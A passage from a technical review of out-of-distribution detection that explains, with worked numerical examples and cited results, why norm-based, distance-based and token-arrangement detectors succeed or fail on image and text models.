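| Jailbreak prompts | 3.27 | 0.836 | 0.455 | 0.765 | 0.850 |
| Hate speech | 1.00 | 0.551 | 0.514 | 0.379 | 0.395 |
| Spam | 2.34 | 0.919 | 0.530 | 0.828 | 0.848 |

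Matching kept only 30% of the spam data, so the lower figure applies to messages whose lengths are common in both groups. Length may not have caused the whole drop, because the remaining messages may differ in other ways.

Massive activations may explain why Input-D²H depends so much on length, although Saghir did not test this. One half of the score is the average distance between the tokens' vectors and their mean. Suppose the first token's vector has length M and the others are close to zero. For T tokens, the average distance is 2M(T − 1)/T², which is 0.18M for ten tokens and about 0.02M for 100. The other half is the largest jump between layers in the mean vector of the 50% of tokens that receive the most attention. Those tokens would normally include the first, so the mean jumps by about 2M/T when the massive activation forms, which is 0.2M for ten tokens and 0.02M for 100.

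Both halves therefore shrink as a text gets longer, and the detector treats small values as a sign of unfamiliar text. If Qwen3-0.6B has massive activations at the first token, as larger Qwen3 models do, the detector would rate long messages as unfamiliar regardless of their content.

The trajectory radius summarises each text with nine features, such as how much the vectors turn between layers, how widely the tokens' vectors spread, and how large the outputs of attention are relative to those of the feed-forward blocks. The score is the Mahalanobis distance from the average of 200 to 250 normal texts. A larger distance should mean a less familiar text, but for hate speech and toxic conversations the AUROC was below 0.5, so the unusual texts tended to be closer to that average than the normal ones.

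The nine features behind the distance score were informative. A linear classifier trained on labelled examples of them reached an AUROC of 0.644 on new hate speech data with similar text lengths, while the distance score had an AUROC of 0.444. On toxic conversations, the classifier reached 0.656 and the distance score 0.457, although the distance score's result was too uncertain to rule out chance.

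Both results are possible because the average squared distance from the reference has two parts:

average squared distance = (distance of the group's centre from the reference)² + spread of the group around its own centre.

Suppose one feature takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3 for normal texts and 1 and 2 for unusual ones, and distance is measured from 0. The normal texts have a mean of 0 and a variance of 5, so their average squared distance is 5. The unusual texts have a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, so their average squared distance is only 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. Ranking texts by distance gives an AUROC of 0.375. A classifier that has learned that unusual texts tend to have higher values reaches 0.69.

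The hate speech data had the same structure. Compared with normal texts, its centre added 0.38 to the average squared distance, but its smaller spread subtracted 2.08. For spam, both the centre and the spread increased the distance, by 5.09 and 4.34, and the score ranked the groups correctly.

To test the role of spread, Saghir moved the features of the unusual texts towards or away from their own centre until both groups had equal spread. This raised the AUROC for hate speech from 0.444 to 0.545 and for toxic conversations from 0.457 to 0.572, but lowered it for spam from 0.742 to 0.636. Spread therefore affects the ranking, but equalising it does not always help. The adjustment also requires labels, and the altered features may not match those of any real text.

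The backward ranking appeared in two more tests, with AUROCs of 0.467 for toxic online comments and 0.435 for ironic tweets. Of ten other comparisons, five were clearly above chance and five were inconclusive. When the OOD texts differed in topic, a nearest-neighbour score based on the angles between last-layer vectors often worked much better than the trajectory radius. It separated world news from sports news with an AUROC of 0.904, compared with 0.681 for the radius.

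Saghir tested distances from a reference, and none of the nine features is the norm of a hidden state, so the results do not show how well the norm would detect any of these texts. But the norm is the distance from zero, so its average square also splits into a part from the group's centre and a part from its spread. A tightly clustered group of unfamiliar texts could have shorter vectors than normal texts even if its centre were farther from zero, and a widely spread group could have longer ones.

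### Detectors that use the arrangement of tokens

Some recent detectors for text combine information from many tokens without reducing each token's vector to its norm. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) begins with a simple example in which averaging fails. Every normal text has two tokens with vectors (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and every unfamiliar text has two with vectors (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pairs average to (0, 0), and all four vectors have norm √2, so neither averages nor norms can separate the two kinds of text.

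AP-OOD learns a set of directions and gives more weight to tokens that point along them. For the direction (1, 1), the two normal tokens score 2 and −2. A softmax gives them weights of about 0.98 and 0.02, so the weighted average of their scores is 1.93. Both unfamiliar tokens score 0, so their weighted average is also 0. The detector compares each text's weighted average with the one for the training texts.

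Hofmann and colleagues tested this on a model trained to summarise BBC news. The OOD texts included Reddit posts and news from other publishers. AP-OOD, trained without any OOD examples, lowered the average FPR95 from 27.84% for the best earlier method they tested to 4.67%. For English-to-French translation, the improvement was much smaller, from 77.08% to 70.37%.

*EigenTrack* (Ettori, Darabi and colleagues, 2025) follows activations while a model generates text. It stacks the vectors from several layers and recent tokens into a matrix and computes its singular values. The squares of the singular values add up to the total squared length of the vectors, and their relative sizes describe whether the vectors lie mostly along a few directions or spread over many. A small recurrent network then tracks how these statistics change from token to token.

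In LLaMA-7B, EigenTrack separated general web questions from questions about European law with an AUROC of 0.924. Ettori and colleagues trained its recurrent network on labelled examples of both kinds, so this result is not comparable with those of detectors that use only familiar examples. The network could have learned any difference between the two sets, including topic or style. The subject of European law was probably familiar to the models, because European legal texts are widely available online, although Ettori and colleagues state that the models had not seen the legal questions in pretraining.

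## Where norm-based detection gives the wrong answer

Image classifiers provide the best evidence for norm-based detection, but even in these networks the length of an activation vector depends on the scale of the input as well as its familiarity. An extreme input can therefore look more familiar than the training data.

### Multiplying an input

Doubling the input to a single ReLU unit with a weight of 1 and no bias doubles its activation. Suppose the logit for "cat" equals this activation and the logit for "dog" is always 0.

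| Input | Activation | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 2 | 88.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 8 | 99.97% |

If every training input lay between 0 and 2, an input of 8 would be OOD, but it would have a higher norm and higher confidence than any training input.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that almost any ReLU classifier behaves this way. For nearly every starting input, multiplying it by a large enough factor brings the probability of some class as close to 1 as one likes. The proof runs as follows:

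1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within a region the same units are active, so each logit is a weighted sum of the input values plus a constant.
2. The regions are convex, so an input that leaves a region as it grows can't enter it again. Because the number of regions is finite, the input eventually stays in one of them for good.
3. In that last region, each logit changes at a steady rate as the factor grows. The fastest-growing logit pulls further and further ahead of the others, and softmax turns the widening gap into a probability that approaches 1.

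The proof assumes that no two logits depend on the input in exactly the same way within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition. The proof covers fully connected, convolutional, residual and pooling layers, but not transformers that rescale each vector with RMSNorm or layer normalisation, because that rescaling is not linear within regions.

The theorem is about confidence, but it also has a consequence for the norm. A network computes its logits by applying fixed weights to the last hidden vector, so the gaps between logits can't grow without limit unless that vector's norm does too.

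Hein and colleagues measured how much scaling this takes by generating images of random pixels and finding the smallest factor that produced 99.9% confidence for each. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for house numbers. Training networks to give low confidence to noise and to images close to it raised the median to 45.3 for CIFAR-10 but left it at 9.9 for CIFAR-100.

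Kang and colleagues' finding that the vectors of unfamiliar inputs tend to shrink is compatible with the theorem. They compared inputs of similar scale that point in different directions, whereas the theorem follows one direction as the scale grows. In the example from the alignment account, the matrix diag(2, 0.1) gave the familiar vector (3, 1) a length of 6.0 and the unfamiliar vector (1, 3) a length of 2.0. Multiplying the unfamiliar vector by 4 gives (4, 12), which the matrix turns into (8, 1.2). The matrix still shortens this poorly aligned vector, from 12.6 to 8.1, but the result is longer than the familiar vector's 6.0.

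Kang and colleagues used natural or altered images with pixel values in the normal range, and their theorems assume inputs of limited length. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum.

That maximum helps, but it does not rule out high confidence. Smoothed noise at the normal scale gave the CIFAR-10 network an average top probability of 82.5%, compared with 94.9% for real photographs. Hein and colleagues also clipped the scaled-up random images to the valid pixel range, and all four networks still had more than 95% confidence on at least 98.7% of them. In the CIFAR-10 test, the scaling factor of 8.1 puts about 88% of pixel values at the maximum, so a typical clipped image is almost uniformly bright. The experiment measured only confidence, so the norms of such images could behave differently.

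Inputs without a fixed range, such as some sensor readings, are more prone to the problem. A norm detector could also make the opposite error and flag a faint but familiar signal as unfamiliar, because halving a familiar input halves its activation in the single unit above.

### Familiar patterns in unfamiliar pictures

An unfamiliar image at an ordinary scale can also get a high score if it contains patterns that the network learned to recognise. The clearest example comes from Park and colleagues' test of their negative-aware norm, the average activation of the active units, on an ImageNet network. The table compares the norm's AUROC with those of the energy score and SSD, which measures distance from the training data.

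| OOD images | Negative-aware norm | Energy | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | 96.94% | 96.17% | 94.08% |
| SUN (scenes) | 92.77% | 88.91% | 88.06% |
| Places (scenes) | 91.46% | 87.70% | 84.70% |
| Texture | 88.09% | 88.90% | 96.96% |

The negative-aware norm is the best of the three on plants and scenes but the worst on textures, where it accepted 43.46% of the images at the usual threshold, compared with 11.63% for SSD.

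Park and colleagues explain that their score is a form of classifier confidence, and a classifier can be overconfident about images far from its training data. The other scores' results on textures fit this explanation. Maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and energy, which also measure classifier confidence, had AUROCs between 84.9% and 88.9%. The nearest-neighbour score, the Mahalanobis score and SSD, which measure distance from the training data in feature space, had AUROCs between 94.2% and 97.0%.

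The two kinds of score can disagree. Suppose, for example, that one unit responds to stripes and another to manes, and the logit for "zebra" is the sum of their activations. Photographs of zebras have activation vectors close to (4, 3), and a piece of striped cloth has the vector (7, 0).

| | Zebra | Striped cloth |
|---|---|---|
| l1 norm | 7 | 7 |
| Logit for "zebra" | 7 | 7 |
| Negative-aware norm | 3.5 | 7 |
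| Distance from (4, 3) | 0 | 4.2 |

The strong response to stripes makes up for the missing mane, so the norm and the logit can't separate the two pictures. The negative-aware norm even ranks the cloth as more familiar. Only the distance shows that the combination is unusual. Li and colleagues make the same point with their classifier of cats and dogs, which may confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog if the picture contains features that distinguish the two.

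Overconfidence probably doesn't fully explain the results on textures. In Park and colleagues' theorem, the number of active units is not a measure of confidence, but counting them still gave an AUROC of only 87.4% on the same images. The large lead of the distance scores also depends on the network. On a vision transformer, the negative-aware norm reached 87.2% on textures, the nearest-neighbour score 89.3% and the Mahalanobis score 84.6%. However, Park and colleagues computed the norm at an added layer and the distances at the transformer's own output.

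Distance scores have a related weakness, because they treat many directions as relevant when only a few of them distinguish ID images from a given OOD set. When Li and colleagues restricted the Mahalanobis score to the most helpful directions for each OOD set, its AUROC on four ImageNet networks rose by more than 10 points on average. The helpful directions did not carry over from one set to another. In a small vision transformer, the best directions for detecting new object classes made the score worse at detecting textures and iNaturalist photographs. A designer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect can't choose the right directions in advance.

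Combining a norm with a distance is more practical. Park and colleagues tried this on a CIFAR-10 network trained with CIDER, a method that suits nearest-neighbour detection. On house numbers, the negative-aware norm had an FPR95 of 73.8%, against 4.4% for the nearest-neighbour score, but on LSUN scenes the norm did better, with 1.2% against 9.9%. Dividing the distance by the norm lowered the average FPR95 over five OOD sets to 11.7%, compared with 18.5% for the distance alone and 30.4% for the norm alone.

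### Differences in length among familiar images

Norms also vary a lot among familiar images, which can disrupt even detectors that aren't designed to measure norms. The Mahalanobis score, for example, uses a single estimate of spread for all classes. Müller and Hein found that this estimate fits poorly when some classes have much longer and more variable vectors than others.

Suppose a network has only one activation, which averages 4 with a standard deviation of 1 in one class and 20 with a standard deviation of 7 in another. The shared variance is (1 + 49)/2 = 25, so the shared standard deviation is 5. An input with an activation of 0 is 4 standard deviations from the first class's mean using that class's own standard deviation, but only 0.8 using the shared one, so the detector accepts it.

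Müller and Hein saw the same effect in SwinV2, a large image transformer. They changed the lengths of the OOD vectors while keeping their directions fixed. The Mahalanobis score detected every OOD image when the lengths were doubled and none when they were halved. It classified even a vector of zeros as in-distribution. A norm score has the opposite bias, towards flagging short vectors as OOD.

The bias also explains some failures on artificial images. A plain black or single-coloured image often produces weak activations and so a short vector. With the original vectors, SwinV2 failed on 10 of 17 kinds of artificial image, meaning that it accepted at least 10% of the images of each of those kinds. After Müller and Hein scaled every vector to length 1, it failed on none.

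This scaling, called Mahalanobis++, lowered the average FPR95 over five OOD sets from 42.5% to 34.9% and helped in 41 of 44 ImageNet networks. The gain was larger, at 10.9 points, on NINCO, whose makers excluded photographs containing ImageNet objects. The improvement is therefore unlikely to come from ID images hidden in the OOD sets.

Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a recipe called augreg, and the norms in such networks hardly varied. In one of them, scaling raised FPR95 from 25.7% to 28.3%. Another transformer shared its design and pre-trained weights but used a different recipe for the final stage of training. Its norms varied widely, and scaling lowered its FPR95 from 54.2% to 38.2%. Some of the variation in norms evidently comes from how a network was trained rather than from the images.

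### Whether removing length proves it useless

A detector can improve when it ignores length, even if length is informative. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* describes a detector that finds the main directions in which in-distribution (ID) vectors vary and measures the part of a new vector outside them. A large outside part is meant to indicate an unfamiliar input, but it also grows with the length of the whole vector. ID inputs typically have longer vectors, so the detector can mistake them for unfamiliar ones.

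Suppose a familiar vector has length 10, an unfamiliar vector has length 4, and each has an outside part of length 2. The detector gives both the same score because it uses only the length of the outside part. Dividing that length by the length of the whole vector gives 0.2 for the familiar vector and 0.5 for the unfamiliar one. The division helps here because familiar vectors are longer.

Müller and Hein found that natural OOD photographs often have longer vectors than ID photographs, which challenges norm-based detection more directly. A detector can still use this difference, but only if the direction is known beforehand. Saghir, whose distance scores ranked some unusual texts backwards, points out that a detector that gets its direction from labelled examples needs more than ID data.

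Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, treat length as something to adjust by degrees. They replace each vector z with

z / ‖z‖^β,

which keeps its direction and changes its length to ‖z‖^(1 − β). Two vectors of lengths 4 and 16 keep those lengths when β is 0. They become 2 and 4 when β is 0.5, and both become 1 when β is 1, as in Mahalanobis++. When β is −0.5, they become 8 and 64, so a negative β exaggerates differences in length.

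The best β varied widely between networks and OOD sets, and was sometimes negative. Janiak and colleagues also propose a way to choose β from ID data alone. It combines two quantities, the number of directions in which neighbouring vectors vary and how quickly the variance within classes falls from one direction to the next. The table gives FPR95 for the Mahalanobis score, averaged over five OOD sets.

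| Network | Original length (β = 0) | Length 1 (β = 1) | β chosen from ID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEiTv2 | 40.2% | 37.6% | 37.2% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned in two stages | 33.5% | 27.8% | 26.4% |
| ViT-L | 25.3% | 28.2% | 25.3% |
| Average of 12 networks | 37.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% |

The average gains are small, but the results differ between networks. Removing length entirely is clearly not the best choice for ViT-L, so length doesn't always hurt detection. This does not show that length tracks familiarity in that network, because changing β also changes how well one shared estimate of spread fits all the classes.

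Neither study used the norm by itself as a detection score. Their results show that not every well-trained network gives familiar inputs longer vectors, but they are compatible with the good results for particular networks and layers, especially those trained to make length informative.

### Choosing a layer and a threshold

A norm score can work at one layer and fail at another, as the collapse of the plain l1 norm at one layer of an ImageNet network showed. Park and colleagues found that deeper layers detected OOD images better and recommended the last hidden layer, but the block selection method of Yu and colleagues often chose an earlier one. When Park and colleagues varied the width of a CIFAR-10 network's last hidden layer from 8 to 4,096 units, the negative-aware norm tended to improve with width, and the plain norm was more sensitive to the change. A designer therefore has to test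 the score on the actual network rather than rely on results from a similar one.

Setting the threshold requires in-distribution examples that the network did not train on. New photographs can have shorter vectors than training photographs, as they did in Draganov and colleagues' networks, so a threshold based on training photographs would reject too many new ones.

Held-out examples can also give a guarantee. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) describes how ranking a score against held-out ID data yields a conformal p-value, which limits the rate of false alarms. For a norm score, the calculation is

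p = (number of held-out norms no larger than the new one + 1) / (number of held-out norms + 1).

If 19 of 999 held-out images have norms no larger than the new image's, p is 20/1,000, or 0.02. A detector that flags every input with p at or below 0.05 will, on average, wrongly flag at most 5% of ID inputs. This holds for any score, even a useless one, because the guarantee doesn't limit how many OOD inputs the detector misses.

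The guarantee also holds only if the held-out images come from the same source as the ID inputs the detector will later receive. If a hospital replaces its scanner, for example, the norms of ordinary scans may shift, and the old threshold may no longer keep false alarms below 5%.

A detector can have an acceptable overall false-alarm rate but a bad rate for one class. If a class with short vectors makes up a tenth of all ID inputs and accounts for every false alarm, an overall rate of 5% means that the detector flags half of that class. Müller and Hein observed a milder imbalance with the Mahalanobis score on SwinV2. The ID images that the score wrongly flagged came from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and from 728 after they scaled the vectors to equal length. Checking false alarms class by class would detect the problem if the held-out set has enough images of each class.

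These precautions assume that nobody is trying to fool the detector. Someone who can alter an input may be able to fool it by giving the input a large norm.
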